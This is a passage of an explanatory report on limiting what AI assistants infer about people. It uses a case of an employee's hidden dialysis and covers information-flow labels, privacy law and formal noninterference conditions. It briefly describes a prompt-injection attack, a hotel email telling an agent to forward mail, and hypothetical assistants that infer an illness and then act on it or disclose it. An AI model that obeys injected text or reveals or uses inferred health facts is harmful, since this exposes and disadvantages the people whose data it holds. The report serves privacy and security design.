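# Can limits on an AI system's inferences be specified and enforced?

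## What it means to limit an AI system's inferences

An inference is a conclusion that a system draws from data, whether or not the data states it. Systems built on large language models draw inferences constantly, and much of their usefulness depends on this. For example, a travel assistant that sees a flight landing at 11:50 p.m. should infer that the passenger will want a hotel near the airport. Limiting a system's inferences means letting it use data while keeping some of the conclusions the data supports out of its reasoning, decisions or messages. The problem belongs partly to computer security, which has studied how information spreads through programs since the 1970s, and partly to newer research on privacy and on AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools.

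Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant for booking business travel and lets it read their calendars, purchases and email. One employee, Ruth, has kidney failure and has told nobody at work. Her calendar marks her as "unavailable" for four hours every Monday, Wednesday and Friday afternoon. Her purchases include regular taxi rides to a street with a hospital. Last spring she emailed a hotel to ask about low-potassium meals. The word "dialysis" appears nowhere, but dialysis in a clinic usually involves three long sessions a week, and a model trained on medical text can draw on that fact. The company has instructed the assistant not to work out, act on or reveal any employee's health condition.

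### Four different rules

That instruction bundles several rules together, and a designer has to pull them apart before enforcing any of them.

The bluntest limit is *do not read*. The assistant never opens Ruth's calendar, so it learns nothing from it, including when she is free to fly. A *derivation limit* (do not derive) lets the assistant open the calendar but forbids it to conclude, even internally, that she is ill. A *use limit* (do not use) forbids it to let that conclusion affect a given decision. Suppose the assistant must propose two engineers for two weeks of installation work in Singapore. If it leaves Ruth off the list because it has guessed at her treatment, it breaks the use limit, even though nobody reads anything about her health. If it leaves her off because she has appointments on six of those afternoons, it arguably does not break the limit, although the list is the same.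 A *release limit* (do not release) forbids the assistant to pass the conclusion to a given recipient or store, such as the travel agency, Ruth's manager, or the notes that the assistant saves for next time.

An assistant can keep some of these rules while breaking others. It might guess the diagnosis but neither use it nor tell anyone. It can also break a release limit without deriving anything, for example if it forwards three months of Ruth's calendar to the travel agency to explain the odd flight times and somebody there works out the diagnosis. *InferPriv* (2026), a test of privacy leaks in AI assistants, measures leakage by what a recipient could infer. A second model, acting as the adversary, receives only the outgoing message, without the task or the sender's stored details, and gets up to three guesses at a private fact about the writer. Its instructions rule out guesses that merely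 repeat a visible request, such as one for a particular meal, so it has to name the private fact behind the request.

Ordinary users seem to draw similar distinctions. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences that a model had drawn from their chat histories. They reacted with curiosity more often than distress. Some wanted wrong inferences corrected or removed. Others accepted accurate inferences as long as they could restrict who else used them, and were markedly less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps than with the company running the chatbot. The paper sorts these preferences by whether they concern generating, retaining or transmitting an inference, which is close to the division between deriving and releasing. However, a study of 18 volunteers' views about a chatbot provider is weak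 evidence of what employees would accept from an employer.

### What models infer from ordinary text

Limits on inference matter largely because models are good at guessing personal facts from someone's text, which researchers call *attribute inference*. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) describes an attacker who puts a person's text *t* into a prompt *P(t)* and gives it to an off-the-shelf model, which returns a guess for each attribute on a list, such as age, location and gender. The attacker doesn't need to train the model and only adjusts the prompt until more of the guesses are correct.

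Attribute inference differs from memorisation, where a model repeats pieces of its training data, and has received far less attention. In *Position*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% dealt with memorised training data or with cryptographic protection of chats. The remaining 8% covered attribute inference, leaks through agents and the gathering of scattered public facts.

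Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 and 2024 that models could infer age, gender, location and occupation from people's writing even after explicit identifiers were removed, according to *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (Seki and Tahara, 2026). In their own pilot with 15 Japanese ChatGPT users, Seki and Tahara asked GPT-5.2 to separate what each user had stated from what it had inferred. For personality, the model's "Thinking" version reported no stated facts for seven of the users but offered an inference about each of those seven.

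The study closest to Ruth's case is *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, by Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026). They built a phone app that collected a user's calendar, contacts, current location and ten photos, passed these to two open models from the Llama 3 family, and showed the user five resulting inferences. The model suggested a pregnancy based on a calendar entry with a name and the word "Ultrasound". It also correctly inferred that a participant had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and took Concerta for it. The 465 participants rated 48.8% of the inferences accurate and another 16.7% somewhat accurate. They rated 59.3% accurate when the model's stated reasoning cited calendar events or reminders.

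Those percentages cover every topic, and only about one inference in nine concerned a medical or mental health condition, so they are not a success rate for diagnoses. The models were also prompted to look for sensitive facts, and a second pass kept the guesses most likely to be sensitive, specific and accurate. A travel assistant doing its ordinary work would do neither. On the other hand, the models were weak by the standards of late 2026 and had only about three minutes per person. Participants called 17.8% of the inferences extremely inaccurate, and an employee could lose the Singapore trip over a wrong guess about an illness as easily as over a right one.

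Newer models can infer personal attributes well from a single conversation. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) took 240 profiles from a US national health survey, had one model play each person in a chat about their troubles, and asked GPT-5.4 to infer 21 attributes from the transcript. It guessed about nine attributes per conversation, and its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. The experiment probably overstates how much real conversations reveal about mental health, because the simulated patients were too forthcoming about their symptoms. The level of a person's depression was evident in 86% of the synthetic chats but only 27% of a set of real counselling transcripts. Real clients revealed their age and sex far more often than the simulated ones, so the experiment probably understates how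 much real conversations reveal about attributes other than mental health.

In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 anonymous reviews written for a 2020 machine learning conference, one at a time, with no web access and no list of candidates. Neither the reviews nor their authorship had ever been public. The model named the right reviewer for 55% of some 15,000 reviews because its training data included other writing by the same people. The method works poorly on people whose writing is unfamiliar to the model. A slightly older model, Claude Opus 5.5, could not identify the writer of any of 91 stories by people unfamiliar to it. Ruth has published nothing, so this method poses little risk to her, but the result still matters for her employer. The model combined the text it was given with knowledge it already had, so a company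 cannot tell what its assistant can conclude just by listing the files it may open.

The company also can't rely on Ruth to judge what is safe to write down. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) asked 240 Americans which personal attributes a model could infer from short texts, and they did only slightly better than chance. When the participants tried to rewrite the texts to block an inference the researchers had pointed out, they succeeded in 28% of cases. Paraphrasing was the most common strategy and the least effective. Making the text vaguer or more ambiguous worked better.

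### Why access control covers only the first rule

The standard protection for confidential data is access control, a list of who may open which file. It can stop a program from reading a file, but as Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) point out in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, a survey of three decades of research, it does not govern what a program does with data after reading it. Access could be granted only to programs that will not leak the data, but an access list cannot identify those programs, which are exactly the ones that already obey a stronger rule about where information goes. In Ruth's case, the company would have to know beforehand that the assistant can be trusted with her calendar, which is what it was trying to determine.

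*Information-flow control* is the family of methods that tries to follow data after the reading. Its basic device is the *label*, a tag on a piece of data that records how secret or how trustworthy it is, or who may read it. When a program computes something new, the result takes its label from everything that went into it. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe a version in which the label is a set of permitted readers and a derived item may go only to people who appear in all the sets. Suppose that Ruth, her manager and the travel desk may read her calendar, while Ruth, the finance office and the travel desk may read her purchases. A note that the assistant writes from both then carries the label

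{Ruth, manager, travel desk} ∩ {Ruth, finance, travel desk} = {Ruth, travel desk},

and the system should refuse to send it to her manager. The check does not depend on the assistant's good judgement. It is also blind to meaning. The label records which sources fed the note, and it would be the same whether the note read "prefers morning flights" or "is on dialysis". So labels can hold back harmless text along with the harmful, and they would let the travel desk read the diagnosis.

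### The agent loop and who can watch it

Where such a check could sit depends on how an agent runs. The *model* is the language model itself. *Tools* are outside functions that the model can request, such as reading a calendar, sending an email or buying a ticket. The *planner* chooses which tool to call next, and *memory* holds whatever the agent keeps for later. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual cycle. Suppose someone asks the agent to book Ruth a trip to Lyon. The surrounding program sends the model the request and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a request for the calendar tool. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer.

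In the simplest design, then, once Ruth's calendar enters the conversation, it is part of the input to every later step, including the step where the agent writes to the hotel. Memory can keep the information available after the task ends. In *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in agents, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) warn that what an agent stores in one session can surface in another session with a different user.

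A release limit also has to name the observer it protects against. The recipient of a message sees its text. The operator of a tool sees the requests sent to it, so a map service learns of a search for dialysis clinics in Lyon even if the final itinerary never mentions one. Another agent, perhaps the airline's, sees whatever the assistant sends it while negotiating. The system's owner may see everything, including logs and intermediate reasoning, and here the owner is Ruth's employer, the party she would least like to know. For Lahjouji and Colaco, the key distinction is between observers who see only the final answer and those who see the intermediate steps, because filtering the final answer does not hide those steps. Sabelfeld and Myers make the general point that whether a system protects confidential information depends on what an attacker is assumed to be able to observe. *Noninterference*,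 the best-known formal condition in the field, also has to specify an observer, because it requires that changing a protected input change nothing that observer can see.

### Secrets getting out and hostile text getting in

Everything so far has concerned *confidentiality*, which means keeping secrets from the wrong people. Security researchers pair it with *integrity*, which here means keeping untrusted material from steering what the system does. Sabelfeld and Myers credit Biba with observing that the two mirror each other, since confidentiality stops information from flowing to the wrong destinations and integrity stops it from flowing in from the wrong sources. The same labelling system can serve both. For integrity, the labels are "trusted" and "untrusted", and anything computed from a mixture counts as untrusted.

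The distinction matters because recent agent systems were developed largely out of concern for integrity. Their main target is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. For example, a hotel's confirmation email might contain a line telling the assistant to forward the top message in Ruth's mailbox to an outside address, and an unprotected model may well obey. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft designed their system, FIDES, to track both kinds of label, but their motivation was prompt injection. Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES to address the same threat.

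Stopping prompt injection protects secrets from attackers, but it does much less to stop an assistant from revealing them unprompted. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a model can do similar damage by mistake when all of its data is trustworthy. For example, Kolluri and colleagues' system lets an agent call a tool that sends data out if every recipient is allowed to read the data, or if the agent decided on the call in a trusted context, one that no untrusted text has entered. The second condition keeps the agent useful, and a call prompted by an injected instruction cannot meet it. But if everything the assistant has read so far counts as trusted, and it decides on its own to tell the hotel that Ruth is on dialysis, the message passes the check.

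## Deciding which conclusions to forbid

Before any check can hold back Ruth's diagnosis, someone at the company has to decide which conclusions to restrict, whom to keep them from, and in what circumstances. The instruction in the example, which tells the assistant not to work out, act on or reveal any employee's health condition, leaves most of this undecided. It doesn't specify a recipient or allow exceptions, so it would stop the assistant from finding a dialysis clinic in Lyon even if Ruth asked for one. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), reporting on a three-day workshop of 30 experts in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, make the similar point that accountability for agents in general requires a definition of a breach. They consider drawing such boundaries a substantial challenge in itself, partly because agents adapt to their context and behave differently when chained with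 other agents.

### What the law already restricts

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains two bans that come close to derivation limits. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives their current wording. One covers AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The other covers systems that sort individuals by biometric data, such as measurements of a face or voice, to infer their race, sexual orientation, sex life, religious or philosophical beliefs, politics or trade union membership. A company can break either ban even if nobody acts on the conclusion or hears about it. However, both bans concern selling, deploying or using a system to draw such inferences, so they arguably don't cover a general-purpose assistant that draws one incidentally.

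Neither ban would help Ruth. The second ban's list of traits omits health, and a calendar is not biometric data. For the ban on inferring emotions, the Act's preamble excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, and the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 limit the ban to inferences from biometric data. Under those guidelines, the ban stops an employer from inferring an employee's mood from how she types, but not from what she writes.

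The Act's ban on social scoring is a use limit. It covers scores based on people's social behaviour or their "known, inferred or predicted" characteristics. A company may draw the inferences, but the resulting score must not lead to unfavourable treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate.

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but left these three bans unchanged. It added two others, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, which have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The Omnibus also widened an exemption that lets companies process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias in AI systems. Previously, only providers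 of "high-risk" systems could use it. Its conditions are unusually precise. A company may use sensitive data only if other data would not be enough. It must restrict re-use, keep the data from all other parties, and delete it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. These conditions amount to a use limit and a release limit with an expiry date, but they apply to the data and do not mention conclusions drawn from it.

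*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that the AI Act leaves most regulation of personal data to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing "special categories" of data, including health data, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. "Processing" means almost anything an organisation does with data, so this one prohibition restricts reading, deriving, using and releasing it.

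What counts as health data is less obvious when nobody has written the illness down. The EU's Court of Justice settled a similar question about sexual orientation in 2022, in case C-184/20. A Lithuanian law required the head of a publicly funded body to declare his private interests, and an ethics commission would have published parts of the declaration online, including his partner's name. Readers can usually deduce a person's sexual orientation from their partner's name. The Court held that data that reveals a sensitive trait through comparison or deduction falls within the special categories. In 2024, in case C-21/23, it treated customers' online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data, even though a customer might have been buying for someone else.

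By this reasoning, Ruth's taxi receipts and blocked-out afternoons plausibly count as health data even before a model has processed them. That protects her well in theory, but the category of health data grows as models get better at inference. If a model can infer an illness from almost any mailbox, a strict reading of Article 9 would bar it from reading almost any mailbox.

The Commission considered narrowing the definition. In November 2025, a leaked draft of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, limited the special categories to data that "directly reveals" a sensitive trait. Under that wording, a pattern of visits to a health clinic would have lost its protection, according to Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*. But the version the Commission published on 19 November left the definition unchanged, as Brandstätter (2025)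 reported in *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*.

The published proposal instead adds an exception for developing and operating AI. According to a paper from the Council of the EU, it would apply only if an organisation does not aim to process sensitive data but some remains anyway. Under the Commission's draft, an organisation that finds such data in its system must remove it or, if that would take disproportionate effort, at least keep it from affecting the system's outputs or reaching third parties. For an assistant like Ruth's, this would replace a prohibition on processing with something closer to a release limit. The exception is not yet law. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and talks with the European Parliament could begin only once Parliament had settled its own, according to White's *EU member states finalize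 negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

The California Consumer Privacy Act, by contrast, does not forbid businesses to draw inferences about people. It counts an inference as personal information if a business draws it from other personal information to build a profile of someone's characteristics, behaviour, attitudes or abilities. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that a business must disclose such inferences to the person on request, even if it generated them itself. The Act also lets people restrict how a business uses and discloses their sensitive data, but only if the business collects or processes that data in order to infer characteristics. These limits on use and release apply only when somebody invokes them. Employees have been able to do so since 2023, but Ruth would first have to suspect that the assistant had guessed something.

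### Contextual integrity

Most of these laws rely on lists of sensitive traits. Such a list doesn't show why Ruth's kidney specialist should know about her dialysis but her manager should not. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offered an explanation in a 2004 article, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*. She argues that privacy consists in information flowing in ways that fit the norms of the setting it came from, rather than in secrecy or control over one's data.

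In its later form, the theory describes a flow by five features: the subject of the information, its sender, its recipient, its type, and the terms on which it passes. The terms, which Nissenbaum calls the *transmission principle*, might be that the recipient keeps a confidence, that the subject consents, or that a law compels disclosure. Changing any one of the five can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. If Ruth tells a clinic in Lyon that she needs dialysis on Wednesday, the flow fits the norms of medical care. If the assistant tells her manager the same thing to explain a late flight, the subject and the information are the same, but the sender, recipient and terms differ. The hotel is an intermediate case because it needs to know about the low-potassium meals but not the reason for them.

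Gardhouse and colleagues apply the theory to a personal assistant that schedules a medical appointment. The assistant may need to give the healthcare provider the user's name and medical history, but should withhold financial information. They also warn that if one company runs a user's separate agents for scheduling, personal finance and web browsing, it could combine their information inappropriately, even if each agent holds only what suits its own task.

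Contextual integrity fits inferences less neatly than disclosures, because an inferred fact has no obvious sender. Ruth sent the company only her calendar, from which the assistant could infer a diagnosis. One approach treats the diagnosis as new information with the assistant as its sender, and judges each later transmission separately. This leads to release limits. Another holds that Ruth shared her calendar on the understanding that the company would use it for scheduling, so mining it for illnesses immediately breaks those terms, regardless of who learns the result. This supports a derivation limit, or at least a rule that ties inference to a purpose. The theory alone doesn't settle which approach is right, because that depends on what people in the setting expect, and expectations about AI assistants at work are still forming.

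### Which inferences people accept

Monteiro and colleagues' study of ChatGPT users offers some evidence about those expectations. Its 18 participants all lived in the US, and 15 used language models daily. Each uploaded an exported chat history. One model extracted facts from up to 100 recent conversations, and a stronger one drew inferences from those facts. Participants then rated about 12 inferences each. They had picked half of these themselves, and the software had picked the other half by taking the remaining inferences it scored as most sensitive.

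Average comfort was high, at 3.97 on a five-point scale, but 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Inferences that participants found intrusive but expected had an average comfort rating of 3.17, compared with 1.74 for those they found both intrusive and surprising. These groups are small, with 12 and 23 inferences, but a statistical model of all 215 inferences also linked surprise to discomfort separately from intrusiveness. A diagnosis inferred from gaps in a calendar would probably surprise most people.

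Participants did not welcome every accurate inference. They rated 166 of the inferences accurate, but considered 23 of those of little use for the system to know. One user, who relied on ChatGPT mainly for work, saw no reason for it to remember anything about family or emotions. Participants also objected when the system turned material from a single task into a lasting fact about them. In one case, it treated a detail from a job description that a participant had pasted in as true of that participant. Similarly, Ruth wrote her email about low-potassium meals to get a suitable dinner, and she might well object if the assistant stored it as a fact about her kidneys.

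Comfort also varied with who would use the inference and for what purpose. It averaged 3.75 when the chatbot company used an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it to target ads, and 2.34 when outside tools used it to act on the person's behalf. Each question paired one recipient with one use, so the effects of the two cannot be separated. The study included no questions about employers. It grouped health status with profession and demographics under "identity", so there is no separate figure for health.

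Participants wanted to correct wrong inferences, restrict who could use accurate ones, and have some inferences expire when the task was over. Some also wanted to approve each action that an outside tool based on an inference. To make these choices, they needed to see the messages behind each inference. Monteiro and colleagues therefore propose letting users accept or reject an inference when the system generates it, correct it, restrict it or let it expire while the system keeps it, and approve each recipient and purpose before the system passes it on. They acknowledge that approving every action could become an unreasonable burden. The participants were unusually familiar with AI, but their answers suggest that a single opt-out switch would leave out much of what people care about.

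### A rule for Ruth's assistant

With all this in mind, the company might replace its one-line instruction with something like the following.

- Conclusion: that Ruth has, or probably has, an illness, a disability or a course of treatment, or which one it is.
- Observers: everyone except Ruth, including her manager, her colleagues, the travel agency, hotels, and staff who can read the assistant's logs. The assistant must not send them the conclusion, or material from which they could readily draw it.
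- Decisions: the assistant must not let the conclusion affect whom it proposes for a trip. It may take account of the hours when Ruth is unavailable.
- Exceptions: if Ruth asks for help that depends on her health, the assistant may use the conclusion for that request and tell the provider what she approves. In a medical emergency it may inform the people treating her.
- Duration: the rule applies for as long as the company holds the data, even after Ruth leaves. When a trip ends, the assistant deletes anything about her health that it derived for that trip.

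The rule covers everyone except Ruth because a list of named observers would soon be out of date. For example, if an assistant starts using a new restaurant-booking service, that service becomes an observer that isn't on the list. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the impact assessments the GDPR requires for risky processing assume a fairly stable set of operations, but it is hard to say in advance what data an agent will process or why.

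The rule also has no derivation limit. The assistant could hardly help Ruth find a clinic without inferring that she needs one. It may even need the inference to keep her secret, since it can't recognise that a line about potassium reveals her kidney disease unless it connects the two.

Several parts remain vague. "Readily draw" sets no threshold, so it is unclear whether a message that raises the manager's estimate that Ruth is seriously ill from 2% to 20% would count. In the pharmacy case, the Court of Justice did not require certainty, but it gave no number. The answer also depends on what the observer already knows. A manager who has noticed that Ruth leaves early three days a week needs a smaller hint than a hotel clerk, and anyone who pastes the message into a language model may need a smaller hint still.

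The clause on decisions separates Ruth's illness from her availability, although her illness limits when she is available. An assistant that passes her over for the Singapore trip because she has six afternoon appointments follows the wording of the rule, but she still loses the trip because of her dialysis. The calendar label and the rule's wording don't settle whether that is acceptable, so the company has to decide.

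"What she approves" is unclear too. When Ruth asks for clinics near her hotel, she presumably accepts that a clinic will learn why she needs one, but she may not have thought about the map service that receives the search.

The deletion clause achieves less than it appears to. The assistant can erase its note about dialysis on the evening Ruth gets home, but it can draw the same conclusion from the calendar the next morning.

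## Writing the limit as a formal condition, and what no condition can secure

The rule for Ruth's assistant depends on whether someone could "readily draw" a conclusion, and no program can check a phrase that vague. A checkable version needs an exact condition, which can restrict either how a system's outputs depend on its inputs or what an observer may come to believe. Computer security has mostly used the first kind, and the standard example is noninterference.

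### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced noninterference in 1982. They modelled a computer as a machine that changes state when users issue commands and shows each user some output. Purdue University's *Noninterference and Nondeducibility*, a set of lecture notes, restates their definition in terms of two groups of users, G and G′. G does not interfere with G′ if removing G's commands from any sequence of commands never changes what the members of G′ see. For example, if the medical staff do not interfere with everyone else, nobody else can learn what the staff typed, because their screens would look the same if the staff had typed nothing.

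This version assumes that secrets arrive only through commands and that the machine's starting state contains nothing sensitive. That is a poor fit for an assistant that has a full mailbox on its first day. A simpler version, which Datta, Sen and Tschantz (2018), in *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination*, use, refers to inputs instead. Let *x* be the protected input, *a* everything else the system receives, and *s(x, a)* what the observer sees. The system has noninterference for *x* if

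s(x₁, a) = s(x₂, a) for all x₁, x₂ and a.

For example, let *x* be a "diagnosis" field in Ruth's personnel file, *a* her calendar, purchases and travel request, and *s* the itinerary her manager receives. Noninterference means that the manager's itinerary is the same whether the field contains "kidney failure", "asthma" or nothing at all. The assistant may still read the field, and even use it to put a clinic's address on a page that only Ruth sees. In this respect noninterference is looser than access control, but it rules out every indirect effect on what the manager sees, such as a different flight, a longer message or a missing sentence.

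### When the system samples its outputs

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce two different itineraries even if the diagnosis plays no part. Strict equality would count that as a violation. David Sutherland's condition of *nondeducibility* requires, roughly, only that the secret never make any output impossible, but the Purdue notes show why this is too weak. Suppose a device scrambles a secret message by flipping some of its bits, and an observer sees the result. If each bit has a 50% chance of being flipped, the observer learns nothing about the message. If the chance is 1%, the observer can read nearly all of it. Nondeducibility holds in both cases, because any message could have produced what the observer saw.

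The condition therefore has to compare probabilities. If *R* stands for the system's internal randomness and *o* for a possible output, probabilistic noninterference requires that

Pr[s(x₁, a, R) = o] = Pr[s(x₂, a, R) = o] for all x₁, x₂, a and o.

An assistant violates this condition if it proposes a morning flight in 70% of runs when the diagnosis field is full and in 50% when it is empty, even though it proposes both morning and other flights in each case. *HyperPCTL* (2018) states the condition for programs that produce outputs over many steps, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) adapts it to AI agents. *A Probabilistic Separation Logic* (2019) describes an alternative, in which the secret is drawn at random and what the observer sees must be statistically independent of it. The two conditions are equivalent in many settings.

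Exact equality is hard for a real system to achieve, so Datta and colleagues also define an approximate version, in which the two probabilities may differ by a factor of up to e^ε. ε (epsilon) measures how much influence the designer tolerates, and zero means none. In the flight example, the morning flight is 1.4 times as likely when the field is full, and the later flight is 1.67 times as likely when it is empty. Both ratios must stay within e^ε, so the assistant would meet the condition only if ε were about 0.51 or more.

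### Why a single run cannot show a violation

Many security rules apply to one run of a program at a time. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. A monitor can enforce this rule by detecting when the program reads a file and blocking the next network write. It needs no information about the program's other runs.

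Noninterference is different because it can't be checked one run at a time. Suppose one program prints the result of a fair coin toss and another prints a secret bit. Only the second leaks the secret, but each of its runs looks exactly like a possible run of the first. A rule applied to each run separately therefore can't accept every run of the first program and reject any run of the second. Clarkson and Schneider make the same point with a program that outputs 0, 1 or the secret. They use the term *hyperproperty* for a requirement of this kind, which applies to the whole set of runs a system can produce.

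In a deterministic system, two runs are enough to expose a violation if they have the same unprotected inputs but different protected inputs and different visible outputs. To prove that no violation exists, an analyst can put two copies of the program side by side, give them the same unprotected inputs, and prove that their visible outputs always match, whatever the protected inputs are. Clarkson and Schneider generalise this method to any condition that some fixed number of runs can refute. With a sampled model, however, a pair of runs proves little, because the violation is a difference in how often each output occurs. Telling a 50% chance of a morning flight from a 51% chance takes tens of thousands of runs for each value of the protected inputs.

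A monitor that watches the assistant at work sees only one real diagnosis and one itinerary at a time. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties (Extended Version)* (2019) explains that a monitor that can only observe runs may catch some violations but can never confirm that a system complies, because there may be runs it hasn't seen. For some conditions it can't even catch violations. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) discusses a rule under which every run must look, from the outside, like some run that started from a non-secret state. If no such run has appeared yet, one might appear later, so the monitor can never declare a violation.

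Their remedy is to construct the missing runs. The designer supplies a function that generates a set of runs covering everything the system could do from a non-secret start, and the monitor raises an alarm if the real run matches none of them. This lets a monitor check more, but it requires a reasonably precise description of the system. A language model can produce almost any text, so a set covering everything it could do would contain a match for nearly every run, and the monitor would rarely raise an alarm.

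In practice, a monitor has to block too much or settle for a weaker condition. The reader labels used by Kolluri and colleagues block too much, because they would hold back a message even if it would have been identical with the diagnosis field empty. The best-known weaker condition is explicit secrecy, which prevents direct copying but not leaks through the choice of actions. Shutting the system down at the last moment doesn't solve the problem either, because an attacker can learn something from the fact that a run stopped (*Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties*, 2022). For example, if the assistant goes silent only for employees with a diagnosis on file, its silence reveals that they have one.

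A designer can avoid the monitor's problem by running the program more than once. *Efficient Monitoring of Hyperproperties using Prefix Trees* (2021) describes *secure multi-execution*, in which the system runs the program separately for each level of clearance and replaces any input above that level with a default value. The manager's itinerary then comes from a run in which the diagnosis field was blank, so it can't depend on the diagnosis. This method requires extra runs, and the resulting itineraries can conflict. Ruth's version might include a clinic visit on Wednesday at 2 p.m. while the manager's version has her on a plane at that time.

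### From 10% to 57%

An even simpler way to get noninterference for the diagnosis field is for the assistant never to read it. Changing the field then has no effect on what the assistant does, so the condition holds exactly. But the assistant still has Ruth's purchases, and may be able to infer the diagnosis from them.

Suppose that 10% of people have some medical condition, and that a certain pattern of purchases appears in 60% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. Out of 1,000 people, 100 have the condition and 60 of them show the pattern. Of the other 900, 45 show it. So 105 people show the pattern, and 60 of them are ill:

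P(ill | pattern) = (0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.060 / 0.105 ≈ 57%.

If the assistant mentions the pattern to a manager who knows these rates, perhaps to explain a taxi bill, the manager's estimate that the employee is ill rises from 10% to 57%. The assistant has kept to noninterference throughout. (The starting rate matters a great deal. If only 1% of people had the condition, the same pattern would raise the estimate to about 11%.)

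Noninterference protects an input, but a limit on inference concerns a proposition about the world, in this case that Ruth is ill. Testing for noninterference means changing the field and nothing else. But if Ruth really had healthy kidneys, her calendar and her taxi rides would be different too. Datta and colleagues describe this as the difference between causation and association. They prove that the two kinds of condition coincide if the protected attribute is statistically independent of the system's other inputs. Ruth takes the taxis because she is ill, so her illness is far from independent of the other inputs.

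If the company extended noninterference to everything that correlates with illness, the condition would cover the calendar, and the itinerary would have to be the same whatever the calendar contained. The assistant would book flights even during dialysis appointments. Datta and colleagues give a similar example. Smoking is associated with cancer, so a ban on any output associated with cancer would also stop a system from revealing that someone smokes, which is usually public knowledge.

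A narrower extension works better for the Singapore decision. Ruth's rule allows the assistant to consider which hours she is unavailable, but not why. Let *h(c)* be the unavailable hours in a calendar *c*. The company can require that any two calendars with the same *h(c)* give Ruth the same chance of selection, and that her purchases and email make no difference to that chance. This is ordinary noninterference with one permitted exception, and it expresses the use limit fairly exactly. Later research on the concept of purpose builds on the same idea.

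Noninterference is a sensible starting point for a use limit because it rules out misuse even when nobody learns the sensitive fact. As Datta and colleagues note, an observer who doesn't know how the fact affects an output can't infer the fact from that output. A release limit concerns what the manager ends up believing, so it needs a condition on beliefs.

### Conditions on what an observer believes

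The strictest condition of this kind goes back to the statistician Tore Dalenius, who proposed in 1977 that access to a database should not let anyone learn anything about an individual that they could not have learned without it. Write φ for the proposition to protect, *B* for what the observer already knows and *o* for the output. The condition is

P(φ | o, B) = P(φ | B).

The probabilities here are degrees of belief, so the same message can meet the condition for a hotel clerk and break it for Ruth's manager. A looser version lets the belief rise or fall by a factor of at most e^ε.

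*Pufferfish*, a privacy framework, instead compares how likely the output would be if Ruth were ill with how likely it would be if she were not, and limits the ratio to e^ε. The designer has to list the secrets and state what observers might already believe. Datta and colleagues prove that a Pufferfish limit of ε also limits changes in belief to ε, and that a limit of ε on changes in belief guarantees a Pufferfish limit of 2ε.

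Other measures average over everything the system might output. *Mutual information* is the average amount by which the output reduces the observer's uncertainty, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. *Min-entropy leakage* measures how much the output improves the observer's chance of guessing the secret in one attempt. Applied to the purchase pattern, the four measures give very different impressions:

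| Measure | What it compares | Result for the purchase pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Change in belief | Belief in the illness after and before | 57% against 10%, a factor of 5.7 (ε ≈ 1.7) |
| Pufferfish | Chance of the pattern among ill and healthy people | 60% against 5%, a factor of 12 (ε ≈ 2.5) |
| Mutual information | Average uncertainty before and after | Falls by 0.13 bits, from 0.47 |
| Min-entropy leakage | Chance that the best single guess is right | Rises from 90% to 91.5% (0.02 bits) |

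The averages are low because the output reveals little about the 895 of 1,000 people who don't show the pattern, but it reveals much more about the 105 who do. Min-entropy leakage can be zero even when the output reveals a lot about some people. If the pattern appeared in 40% of ill people instead of 60%, seeing it would still raise the estimated chance of illness from 10% to 47%. But "healthy" would remain the best guess for everybody, so the measured leakage would be zero. A company that wants to protect Ruth in particular should therefore limit the largest change in belief. Averages are better for comparing the overall leakiness of two systems.

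None of these conditions captures a derivation limit very well. Each needs an observer, and for a derivation limit the observer would have to be someone who can inspect the model's internal state. Once the calendar is part of the model's input, that observer can see it, so a strict limit on belief is violated before the model has reasoned about anything. The condition can't distinguish a model that has concluded that Ruth is ill from one that only has the evidence, and the model could strictly satisfy it only by not reading the calendar.

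### The Dwork and Naor result

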